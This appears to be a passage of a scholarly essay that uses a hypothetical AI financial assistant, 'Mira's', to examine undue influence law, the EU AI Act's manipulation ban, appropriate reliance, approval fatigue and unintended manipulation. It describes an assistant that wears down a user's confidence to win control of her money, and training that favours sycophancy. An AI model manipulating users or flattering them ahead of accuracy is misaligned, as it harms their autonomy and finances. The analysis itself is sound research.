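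Haughey's approach suits AI systems better because a court could look at who benefited without asking what anyone intended. But the outcome would then depend largely on how the provider makes its money. If the provider earns a commission on every trade, its gain is easy to see. If Mira pays the same subscription whether or not the assistant trades, it is harder to say what the provider gained from her permission, even though she is just as dependent. Haughey also allows benefits that the client has authorised, such as an agreed fee, and the only defence for an unauthorised benefit is the client's informed consent. So a court might still have to consider what Mira understood, at least about the fees.

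Suppose Mira takes the form to a human financial adviser for independent advice, and the adviser asks an AI system running on the same model as her assistant to review her accounts. The House of Lords quoted with approval a 1911 judgment requiring the adviser to be "free from any taint of the relationship", but it still allowed the wife's solicitor to act for her husband too. Its main reason was that, when advising her, the solicitor owes duties to her alone and must withdraw if other interests might inhibit his advice. It also considered that a second solicitor would add to the cost and that a family solicitor may know the couple better.

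The human adviser owes Mira these duties but a model does not, and it would be unwise to count on a model to notice a conflict and withdraw. The comparison therefore supports using AI in the review only if the adviser also examines the accounts, rather than just signing and forwarding the output.

The effect of sharing a model depends on where the slant came from. If the provider instructed the assistant to dwell on losses, another copy of the model without that instruction might give Mira a fair picture. If the slant came from training, the second copy may repeat it, and Mira would probably take their agreement as confirmation. An adviser who works from the assistant's summary of Mira's record will miss her successes, whichever model they use. A requirement like Lord Nicholls's, that the solicitor get his figures from the bank, would avoid this.

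### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act deals with the technique more than the relationship. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system if four conditions are all met, as the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
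3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes one she would not otherwise have taken.
4. Her distorted behaviour causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission interprets some of these conditions broadly. The manipulation can be unintentional, since a system may learn it from its training data or because it earns better ratings. But if the behaviour is incidental, the ban does not apply to a provider that took appropriate precautions. People can make an informed decision only if they know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. The Commission also borrows from consumer law the principle that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.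 Authorities normally consider the effect on an average person, but they may consider the effect on a particular individual if the system tailors its manipulation to her.

The fourth condition narrows the ban considerably because the harm, which may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, has to be significant. The Commission considers how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is. The Commission also says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

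A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Dependence on an assistant is presumably excluded too, since it is common and need not come from belonging to any of these groups. In that case, Mira would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

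Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent harm that builds up over months of seemingly insignificant conversations, and warns that labelling a chatbot as AI may deepen people's trust in it. Krook is mainly concerned with therapeutic chatbots, but the worry applies to Mira's messages, none of which would look alarming by itself. The Commission does count cumulative effects when it assesses harm, so the more likely problem is that nobody examines the whole series of messages.

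*Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025 and describes the guidelines as non-binding. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* says the penalties have applied since 2 August 2025. An amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that it rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban on manipulation still applies in December 2026. The law also added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* says they cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse.

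### Mira under both tests

*Etridge* is English law and the AI Act is EU law, so they would not normally govern the same dispute, but each can be used to test Mira's three permissions. The comparison case passes both tests because Mira did not yet depend on the assistant, her reasons for signing are easy to understand, and nobody used a manipulative technique.

Both tests mostly fail to cover the default case, although Mira never knowingly gave the permission. She was a new customer with no history of trusting the provider, so a court would have no relationship from which to presume influence. The AI Act applies only if an AI system deploys the technique, and an ordinary web form with a switch already on probably isn't one. Consumer law on interface design is a more promising way to challenge the default.

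In the self-doubt case, Mira could easily show that she trusted the assistant with her finances. It is less clear that her permission calls for explanation. Busy people often hire investment managers, and $2,000 a month may be a modest sum for her. But she had handled her own money reasonably well, and she gave up control with no end date, at a limit the assistant suggested. If a court decided that this called for explanation, the provider would have to give one, and it would struggle because nobody independent had advised her. Otherwise, Mira could still try to prove undue influence directly, using the messages as evidence. The wives in *Etridge* rarely had evidence as good, because conversations at home leave no record.

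The messages also fit the second and third conditions of the AI Act's ban reasonably well. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people don't notice the rest, and Mira did not know how the assistant was affecting her. If it then lost much of her savings, a regulator would have a plausible case. The regulator could also act without a complaint from Mira, which matters when the victim is satisfied.

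If the assistant doubles her savings, Mira could still have the permission set aside, because the House of Lords held in an earlier case that undue influence does not require a bad bargain. A court is less likely, though, to be suspicious of a deal that turned out well. Under the AI Act, a regulator would have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely when she signed, or that some other harm followed. Her lost confidence is a real injury, but the messages caused it before she signed anything, and the Act requires the harm to come from what the messages led her to do.

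## Delegation judged by how well the system performs

Someone who judges delegation by results would find it perverse to treat Mira's permission as invalid after the assistant had doubled her savings. People mostly delegate a task because they want it done well, and they judge an accountant by how well she does the accounts, regardless of why they hired her.

Judging by results also lets an overseer compare the assistant's decisions with Mira's without settling what Mira understood or whether the messages manipulated her. She can treat a refusal as a mistake, too. The accounts based on consent, manipulation, endorsement and undue influence cover only faults in a "yes", so by their standards nothing is wrong if Mira turns down a good assistant out of groundless suspicion and goes on paying $340 a year in late fees.

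### Authority that serves the person

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He calls his theory the service conception. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, examines it as a reply to the philosopher Robert Wolff, who had argued that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy.

Its central claim is the normal justification thesis. An authority is justified if a person conforms better to the reasons that already apply to her by following it than by deciding for herself. If Mira has reason to pay her bills on time, and the assistant pays more of them on time than she would, it passes this test for bills. Raz adds that an authority should base its directives on those same reasons. An assistant that picked funds for the commission they pay would fail this requirement, even if the funds did well.

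Raz also holds that a directive replaces the person's own judgment on the matter, which sounds like the surrender that Wolff objected to. One argument for Raz's view is that Mira benefits from the assistant's greater skill only if she follows it at least sometimes when she thinks it is wrong. If she follows it only when she agrees, she always does what she would have done anyway.

The parallel with AI is only partial. Raz was writing about authorities that claim to impose duties, as governments do, and Mira has no duty to obey her assistant. But the assistant moves the money itself, while a government usually leaves people to carry out its orders.

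Raz has other conditions besides performance. Authority is justified only on matters where getting the decision right is more important than making it oneself. Choosing a savings account is probably such a matter, choosing a husband is not, and deciding how much to lend a sister seems to fall in between. People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* explains this as being able to form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy. Placani thinks this condition is a problem for the theory. It is certainly a problem for Mira, who would need a reliable view of how the assistant's decisions compare with her own.

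### Matching reliance to ability

Automation researchers arrived at a similar standard by studying operators who trusted machines too much or too little. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called excessive reliance on a machine "misuse" and unwarranted neglect of one "disuse". In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for trust that matches what a system can do, which sometimes means reducing that trust.

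A machine that usually works makes misuse more likely, because people stop checking it. Researchers call this automation complacency. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts some of the older evidence. Norman Mackworth found in the late 1940s that people watching for rare signals became much worse at spotting them within half an hour. In a flight simulation that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999, an automated aid occasionally failed to flag a problem. People with the aid missed 41% of these problems, compared with 3% for people without it.

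Appropriate reliance means relying on a system where it does better than one would oneself, and not where it does worse. To state this formally, suppose that Mira's decisions fall into several kinds. For each kind *k*, let *w*ₖ be its share of all her decisions, *p*ₖ the proportion she gets right by herself, *s*ₖ the proportion the system gets right, and *d*ₖ the proportion she delegates. Her overall accuracy is then

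*A* = Σ *w*ₖ [(1 − *d*ₖ)*p*ₖ + *d*ₖ*s*ₖ]

Delegating a decision raises *A* where *s*ₖ is greater than *p*ₖ and lowers it where *s*ₖ is smaller. Reliance is therefore fully appropriate when she delegates every decision of the kinds the system makes better and none of the kinds she makes better. Compared with this, over-reliance lowers *A* by *w*ₖ*d*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *s*ₖ) for each kind of decision she makes better, and under-reliance lowers it by *w*ₖ(1 − *d*ₖ)(*s*ₖ − *p*ₖ) for each kind the system makes better. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, so a real assessment would have to give more weight to a ruinous investment than to a late bill.

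Suppose half of Mira's decisions concern bills and half concern investments. She is right 75% of the time on each kind. The assistant is right 95% of the time on bills and 65% on investments.

| What Mira delegates | Bills | Investments | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Everything | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Only bills | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Only investments | 75% | 65% | 70% |

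Mira scores higher by handing over everything than by handing over nothing, but five points lower than by delegating only the bills. An auditor who compared only the first two rows would miss this and conclude that she should hand over everything. The last two rows differ by 15 points even though the amount of delegation is the same, so the amount someone delegates is a poor guide to whether she delegates well.

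Bills and investments are easy to tell apart, but users often can't tell which decisions a system handles well. Suppose the two kinds of decision looked alike and Mira sorted each one correctly with probability *q*. Her accuracy would be 70 + 15*q* per cent, which would beat delegating everything only if *q* were above two-thirds. Below that, delegating everything would be the sensible policy, even though it looks careless.

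Experiments usually score individual answers rather than kinds of decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that appropriate reliance then means following advice when it is helpful and keeping one's own view when it isn't. How often people agree with the AI is a poor measure of reliance, because they might have given the same answer without it. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer first and count how many people change it after seeing the AI's advice.

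Scoring single answers can count sensible delegation as over-reliance. If Mira leaves her bills to a system that is right 95% of the time, she will accept a mistake in one bill out of 20. The score counts each of these mistakes against her, even though her policy was the best one available unless she could spot the individual errors.

People may not be able to spot wrong AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time, through interfaces that gave them different amounts of information. From the least informative interface to the most, the share of correct advice that participants followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Because most of the advice was right, agreeing with more of it raised their accuracy from about 62% to 67%. They would have scored 75% if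 they had followed all of it.

### Following wrong advice

That result supports deferring to a system that is better than its user, but people also defer to systems that are worse than they are. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let some of them consult a chatbot. On a random half of the puzzles, hidden instructions made the chatbot confidently give the tempting wrong answer with a short explanation. In the first of three experiments, which had 359 participants, those with access consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

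Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as they faced more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

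Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, people with the chatbot got about 51% right, slightly more than people without it. An assistant that was wrong half the time therefore did not lower overall accuracy, and Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational". The 79.8% figure may also overstate how much people deferred, since many would have given the same wrong answers without the chatbot. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot misled them.

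*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, designed so that following the AI's advice would not be sensible. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. A model trained largely on online text was unlikely to know these details, and the one used was almost always wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

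In the first experiment, participants declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Participants who gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. When the researchers displayed the AI's advice automatically, people declined 1% of questions when no money was at stake and 7% when it was.

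Declining to answer is a useful option for Mira, who can leave a fund alone until she knows whether to sell it. An assistant that always has a recommendation makes this option easy to forget, whether or not anyone intends that. The film questions can't show how often assistants mislead people in practice, because the researchers picked them to make the model fail, and newer models answered many correctly.

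*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience which systems to trust. Students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the student had said.

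When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot persuaded 95% of those it had always helped and 61% of those it had always misled. In a second experiment, students never learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%. The students had been unsure of their answers to the fifth question, so many might have switched anyway. A third experiment, with 420 students, instead used the question that each had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, a chatbot with a perfect record talked 67% of students out of the right answer, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

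Most people trusted the chatbot from the start and trusted it less after seeing mistakes. In a fourth experiment, a chatbot persuaded people in 83% of trials, while human advisers did so in 65%. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial advice often comes late, which puts Mira closer to the students who never learned the answers. An investment can also do well or badly for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

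These chatbots had instructions to persuade people as effectively as they could, and permission to say false things. The experiments therefore show how poorly people detect a misleading adviser, but they are weaker evidence about honest mistakes. The film questions are better evidence on that point. In the first of those experiments, a live model couldn't answer the questions correctly and had no instructions to persuade anyone, but people relied on it anyway, so misplaced reliance can occur without manipulation.

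### Making people think first

Designers have tried to reduce over-reliance with cognitive forcing functions, which are measures that make people stop and think before they accept an AI's output. These might require users to give their own answer first, or to say why the AI could be wrong.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two questions on 214 people who were reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing. One group was asked to identify what the plan assumed, a second was asked how the result would change if a key step were different, a third got both questions, and a fourth got neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to people's mental effort. Asking both questions may have been useless or even harmful. Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked,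 since they thought the question about changing a step was more helpful.

Reducing over-reliance is only half of the aim, though. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in images, first alone and then after seeing advice from a language model. The researchers added a disclaimer to the advice, highlighted its uncertain parts, or left its answer implicit. These measures made people rely less on bad advice but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. In some settings, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions worsened automation bias.

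The worked example suggests why such measures can disappoint. If a warning made Mira delegate less of everything, she would avoid some bad investments but pay some bills late. To reach 85%, she has to change which tasks she delegates, and for that she needs information about where the assistant is weak.

Feedback seems to help people tell good advice from bad. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share of correct advice that they followed rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, because the same people got both. Even these participants accepted most of the wrong advice.

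### Approval and experience

Software development offers the best data on how people's reliance changes as they get used to an AI agent. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

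Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because they learned to trust it after finding it usually good, or because they became inattentive. Yu and colleagues rule out smaller submissions, since submissions did not shrink, and general leniency, since approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the same months. They favour inattention, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely.

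That argument is weak. Better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, so approvals would rise and comments would fall even if she read every line. Someone with good reason to trust an agent might also reasonably check it less and spend the time elsewhere. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and they accept that approving more of it would be rational if the agents had improved. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found rising approval of agents' code but says the change may be small.

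Researchers can separate trust from inattention by planting errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to carry out an action. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

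The decline looks like approval fatigue, in which frequent requests wear down people's attention. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They also had no projects of their own to lose, so they might take more care with their own savings.

Users are less passive when they have something substantial to judge. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, they reject 39% of the plans. Since a plan invites suggestions, many of these users may only want changes, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans. If so, Mira would exercise more control by reviewing a monthly plan for her money than by approving 60 payments one at a time.

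Anthropic responded to these findings by having an automated check, instead of the user, review most actions by default. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Judged by results, this is a clear improvement. However, the company has an interest in the comparison, and the block rate doesn't measure how many harmless actions the check would stop. The change also means people now delegate the supervision as well as the work.

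jc-aiwiki, a summary of the earlier Anthropic study of experienced users, gives the figures behind it. People let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions when they were new and in over 40% after 750 sessions, while their rate of interrupting it rose from 5% to about 9%. The study, which The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, describes "a steady accumulation of trust", but notes that the product initially requires approval for everything, so some users may only have been changing a setting they never liked. The interruptions are the best sign that these users had not stopped paying attention. People who had would be unlikely to step in more often.

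Visible mistakes also make people more cautious. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to decide what data an imaginary assistant could share. When the assistant made mistakes, fewer were willing to have their permissions applied automatically. Even so, participants often allowed too much or too little. To spare users the requests, the researchers then trained a model that predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Such a model would learn from whatever people approved, so if Mira had been clicking without reading, it would keep approving things for her that she had never considered.

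### Choices people would rather not make

People may also overrate a system because they want to be rid of a decision. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments in which 5,639 participants faced a choice between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A for seven children. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate the choice, some to another participant and others to an AI. They learned nothing about how the delegate would decide, and those who delegated would never find out the result.

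In the first experiment, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Earlier research had found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions, but they seem to mind less when the decision would otherwise be theirs.

In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI and gave a reason said that it would decide better, though nobody had told them anything about its quality. Only 4% said so of the human delegate. The second experiment tested whether this belief was self-serving by comparing participants who faced a real donation with others who faced a hypothetical one. The stakes should not have affected sincere, settled views of AI. But among participants who could delegate to the AI, average ratings of its ability were 2.81 out of 5 when the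 donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among participants whose delegate was a person, ratings of AI averaged 2.47 in both groups.

The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the difference is good evidence that wanting to hand over a decision can improve someone's opinion of the system that would make it. The effect is small, the average rating stayed below the middle of the scale, and most participants kept the decision for themselves. Still, the effect would be a problem for anyone hoping that people will match their reliance on a system to its ability, because people's estimates of that ability depend partly on how much they want to rely on the system.

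In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. About 35% involved ChatGPT in the decision, even though doing so took much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than those who decided alone. Generous people were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which suggests that they used it to ease their consciences. Because participants chose whether to involve it, those who did may also have differed in other ways.

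Mira's relief in the self-doubt case could have a similar source. Managing money includes some unpleasant choices, such as whether to stop helping a relative. If she wants the assistant to make these choices, she has a motive to believe that it is wise, and she could come to believe this without any influence from a designer. It is also unclear what good performance would mean for such a choice. The donation experiments had no correct answer, so no accuracy rate could have shown whether people were right to delegate.

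### When manipulation produces the right reliance

A manipulator can get people to rely on a system exactly as much as they should. Suppose the provider knows that its assistant is better than Mira at bills and worse at investments. For months, the provider sends her messages about her late payments and none about her trades, until she feels incapable of paying a bill. She delegates the bills, keeps the investments and gets 85% of her decisions right. The formula gives her the highest possible score because it doesn't account for why she delegated. Anyone who thinks that Hüholt and Szech's participants should have had better reasons for trusting the AI must also think that this score leaves something out.

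Someone who defends judging by results could reply that the score covers too short a period. Suppose an update reduces the assistant's accuracy on bills from 95% to 70%. In the comparison case, Mira knows why she delegated, so she may notice the missed payments and take the bills back, which leaves her at 75% overall. In the self-doubt case, she blames herself or sees no alternative, so she keeps delegating them and falls to 72.5%. On this argument, manipulation harms performance in the long run because it keeps people from adjusting how much they rely on a system to how well it works.

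This gives an overseer who cares only about results a good reason to worry about manipulation, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The provider could monitor the assistant's accuracy and adjust its messages after every update, so that Mira always delegated the right things. Her reliance would then match the system's ability perfectly, but the provider would be the one keeping it matched. Mira could still complain about how the provider treated her, as with other manipulation that benefits its target.

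It seems better to concede that good performance is not sufficient. Under Raz's own theory, it also matters whether a person can know that the authority deserves to be followed and whether she ought to decide the matter herself. In the self-doubt case, Mira cannot reliably tell how the assistant compares with her, because the messages have distorted her view of herself.

A decision to delegate can be the person's own even if the system performs poorly, unless "performance" includes everything she cares about. In the comparison case, Mira might learn that the assistant handles her bills slightly worse than she would, and keep it anyway because she would rather have her Sunday evenings free. Good performance is still necessary for some purposes. A bank should not offer an assistant that loses its customers' money, however freely they sign up.

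## Whether an AI system can manipulate without intending to

In the self-doubt case, Mira can complain about the provider no matter how well the assistant performs, because its employees planned the messages that wore down her confidence. Suppose instead that nobody planned them. The provider trained the assistant partly on whether users accepted its offers. Users accepted more often after reading about their past mistakes, so the assistant learned to keep mentioning users' mistakes. No employee asked for this or noticed it. Mira reads the same messages, feels the same relief and signs the same form.

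In this unplanned version, it isn't obvious that anyone has manipulated her. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation needs an intention, and if so, whose.

### Requiring an intention

The main argument for requiring an intention is that people can upset one another's judgment by accident. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, describes Alice, who has spent the evening looking at photos of her friends at parties and feels dissatisfied with her life. A friend, Brandon, happens to invite her to a concert at that moment. She is in a poor state to decide, but Brandon doesn't know this, so he hasn't manipulated her. If manipulation were defined only by the effect on Alice, his invitation would count as manipulation.

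The intention to manipulate need not be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Young children also seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans.

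Even an unconscious intention has to belong to someone. When a social media company's algorithm influences users, Graff considers three possible holders of the intention. The first is the company, but philosophers mostly explain a group's intentions in terms of its members' intentions, and companies control their public statements too carefully for those to be good evidence of what they intend. The second is an individual employee, but each employee may be able to deny foreseeing a harm that the company as a whole could have foreseen. The third is the algorithm, but Graff advises critics not to base their case on the algorithm's intentions because whether algorithms have any is so controversial.

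The case for ascribing intentions is perhaps stronger for a language model than for a program that ranks posts. If Mira's assistant wrote "mention the overdraft, then offer to take over" in its working notes, it would be natural to call that a plan. But the assistant could send her the same messages without any such plan. If manipulation requires an intention and nobody had one, then nobody manipulated Mira, even though she read the same words she would have read if the assistant had planned them.

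### Influence that training selects for its effect

The philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors argue that machines can manipulate people without anyone intending it. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) sets out their view with the example of an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, as measured by viewing time and clicks. Once trained, the algorithm has effects the engineer didn't expect. It shows Americans far-right videos that urge insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, and others are repelled but can't stop watching.

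Pepp and her co-authors accept that too much would count as manipulation if it required no intention at all. In another of their examples, Daniel has been sober for three months and has left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has influenced his desires without giving him any reasons, but has not manipulated him.

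They therefore add the condition that behaviour which tends to bypass people's rational decision-making is manipulation only if this tendency partly explains why the behaviour occurs. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching, but the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the face looks as it does.

This gives a clear answer in the unplanned version, since the assistant dwells on Mira's mistakes partly because of how such messages affected earlier users. The answer would differ if the assistant had copied a scolding tone from newspaper columns about money and the tone had never affected its rewards. Mira would be just as discouraged, but the tone's effect on users would not explain why the assistant used it.

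Graff objects that it is often impossible to explain why a neural network produced a particular output. That is a problem for anyone examining a single message, but a provider can often find out what its training rewarded and can compare versions of the assistant trained in different ways. The condition about bypassing rational decision-making is a bigger problem, since Mira thought carefully before she signed. The account would probably be better if it used Renzo's idea that manipulation interferes with how well someone responds to her reasons.

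### Manipulation in a looser sense

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise: manipulation in the strict sense requires intent, but machines can manipulate in a looser sense. It attributes this view to Pepp and her co-authors, though in their Cardiff University article they deny speaking metaphorically or imprecisely. Sven Nyholm's version of the compromise is that technologies exert "manipulation-like" influences.

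The compromise is attractive because calling someone manipulative usually blames them, and it makes little sense to blame a program that can't be held accountable for what it did. But Mira also needs to know whether her permission is valid. If manipulation-like messages distorted her view of herself as badly as deliberate manipulation would have, it is hard to see why her permission should be any more valid.

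One way to deal with this is to separate what happened to Mira from what anyone did to her. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, whatever is wrong with Othello's belief about his wife would still be wrong with it. But if Othello had formed the same belief after a bad dream, it would be tragic but not manipulated.

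On this view, Mira's decision could be manipulated whether or not the assistant has a mind, but she would still have to identify the injustice. The best candidate is probably the company's failure to give her a fair picture of her finances, which it owes her because it sells her the assistant. That seems right, but her complaint then depends on what the company owed her, so some of the dispute shifts to that question.

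### Indifference to reasons

Klenk argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) that manipulation is influence that aims at some effect, using a method that wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the other person. For example, a fraudster who poses as a parent's child in distress wants the money and uses whatever works. He doesn't particularly care whether the parent believes something false.

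*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) applies this to machines by treating an aim as a function. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, even if no individual designer intended to trap anyone. A system that picks the next video has the function of keeping people watching, and whether it shows them a reason to watch doesn't affect which video it picks. The unplanned version of Mira's case fits this account well, because the training rewarded accepted offers whether or not the messages helped her see a reason to accept.

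Klenk's account probably covers too much, as Gorin's does. For example, Klenk thinks that a politician who uses sound arguments only because she expects them to win her the election is, in a sense, manipulating voters. Klenk also concedes that the account might imply that every generative AI system is manipulative. It would then not distinguish an assistant that explains Mira's late fees from one that destroys her confidence.

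A defender could reply that indifference comes in degrees. If a developer also rewards an assistant for accurate and balanced explanations, the assistant writes what it does partly because doing so reveals reasons. Klenk suggests a test that suits this reply. It compares the system's output with what the system would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. In Mira's case, the alternative message would have included the decisions that turned out well. The more the two messages differ, the stronger the evidence of indifference.

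### Careless designers

The remaining approach blames the people who built the system, even if they meant no harm. Marcia Baron argued that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests extending this to designers who take too little care to prevent a system from influencing people in manipulative ways.

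Klenk gives an example of such carelessness. Some website tools test several versions of a page and automatically install the one that sells the most. The winning version may contain a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. The owner wants sales and never asks how the page produces them.

Graff compares the wrong to negligence and takes no position on whether to call it manipulation. On this view, online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. Someone who exposes people to asbestos wrongs them whether or not they later develop cancer. Similarly, Mira wouldn't have to prove that the messages caused her to sign.

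This view also needs a limit, because almost any persuasive product carries some risk to autonomy. Graff limits it to influence likely to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. The view is less helpful if the provider tested the assistant thoroughly and found no problem, because nobody would then be negligent even though Mira would have signed for the same reasons.

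The accounts differ according to how the messages came about.

| Account | Staff planned the messages | Training rewarded their effect | The assistant copied a tone that was never rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention required | Manipulation | Not manipulation, unless the system itself has intentions | Not manipulation |
| Selected for its effect (Pepp and co-authors) | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
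| Indifference (Klenk) | Manipulation | Manipulation | Probably not, since the tone serves no goal |
| Careless design | At fault | At fault if the provider should have foreseen it | At fault if the provider should have noticed it |

The account based on selection seems the most useful for deciding whether Mira's permission is her own, provided its condition about bypassing reason is corrected. It excludes accidents and depends on what the training rewarded, which an investigator can examine without settling whether machines have minds. The account based on carelessness is a better guide to who should pay for her losses.

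### How training on approval can favour flattery

An assistant like Mira's is only worth worrying about if ordinary training could produce it. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then adjust its behaviour, partly with people's judgments, and a common method has three steps:

1. People compare replies or mark them with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will prefer.
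3. The developer trains the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly.

When an AI system is trained on human ratings, whatever raises its score becomes more common, even if the raters couldn't say why they liked it. One result is sycophancy, which means putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy.

A slight preference among raters can lead an assistant to flatter users most of the time. Suppose half of an assistant's possible replies are flattering, raters like these slightly better, and the replies are equally good in every other way. A preference model that has learned this will score each flattering reply a little higher. If the developer generates *N* replies and keeps the one with the highest score, that reply will be flattering unless all *N* are frank, so the probability of keeping a flattering reply is 1 − 0.5ᴺ. That is 75% for two replies and about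 97% for five. In practice, the effect is weaker because replies also differ in accuracy and usefulness, which raters reward too.

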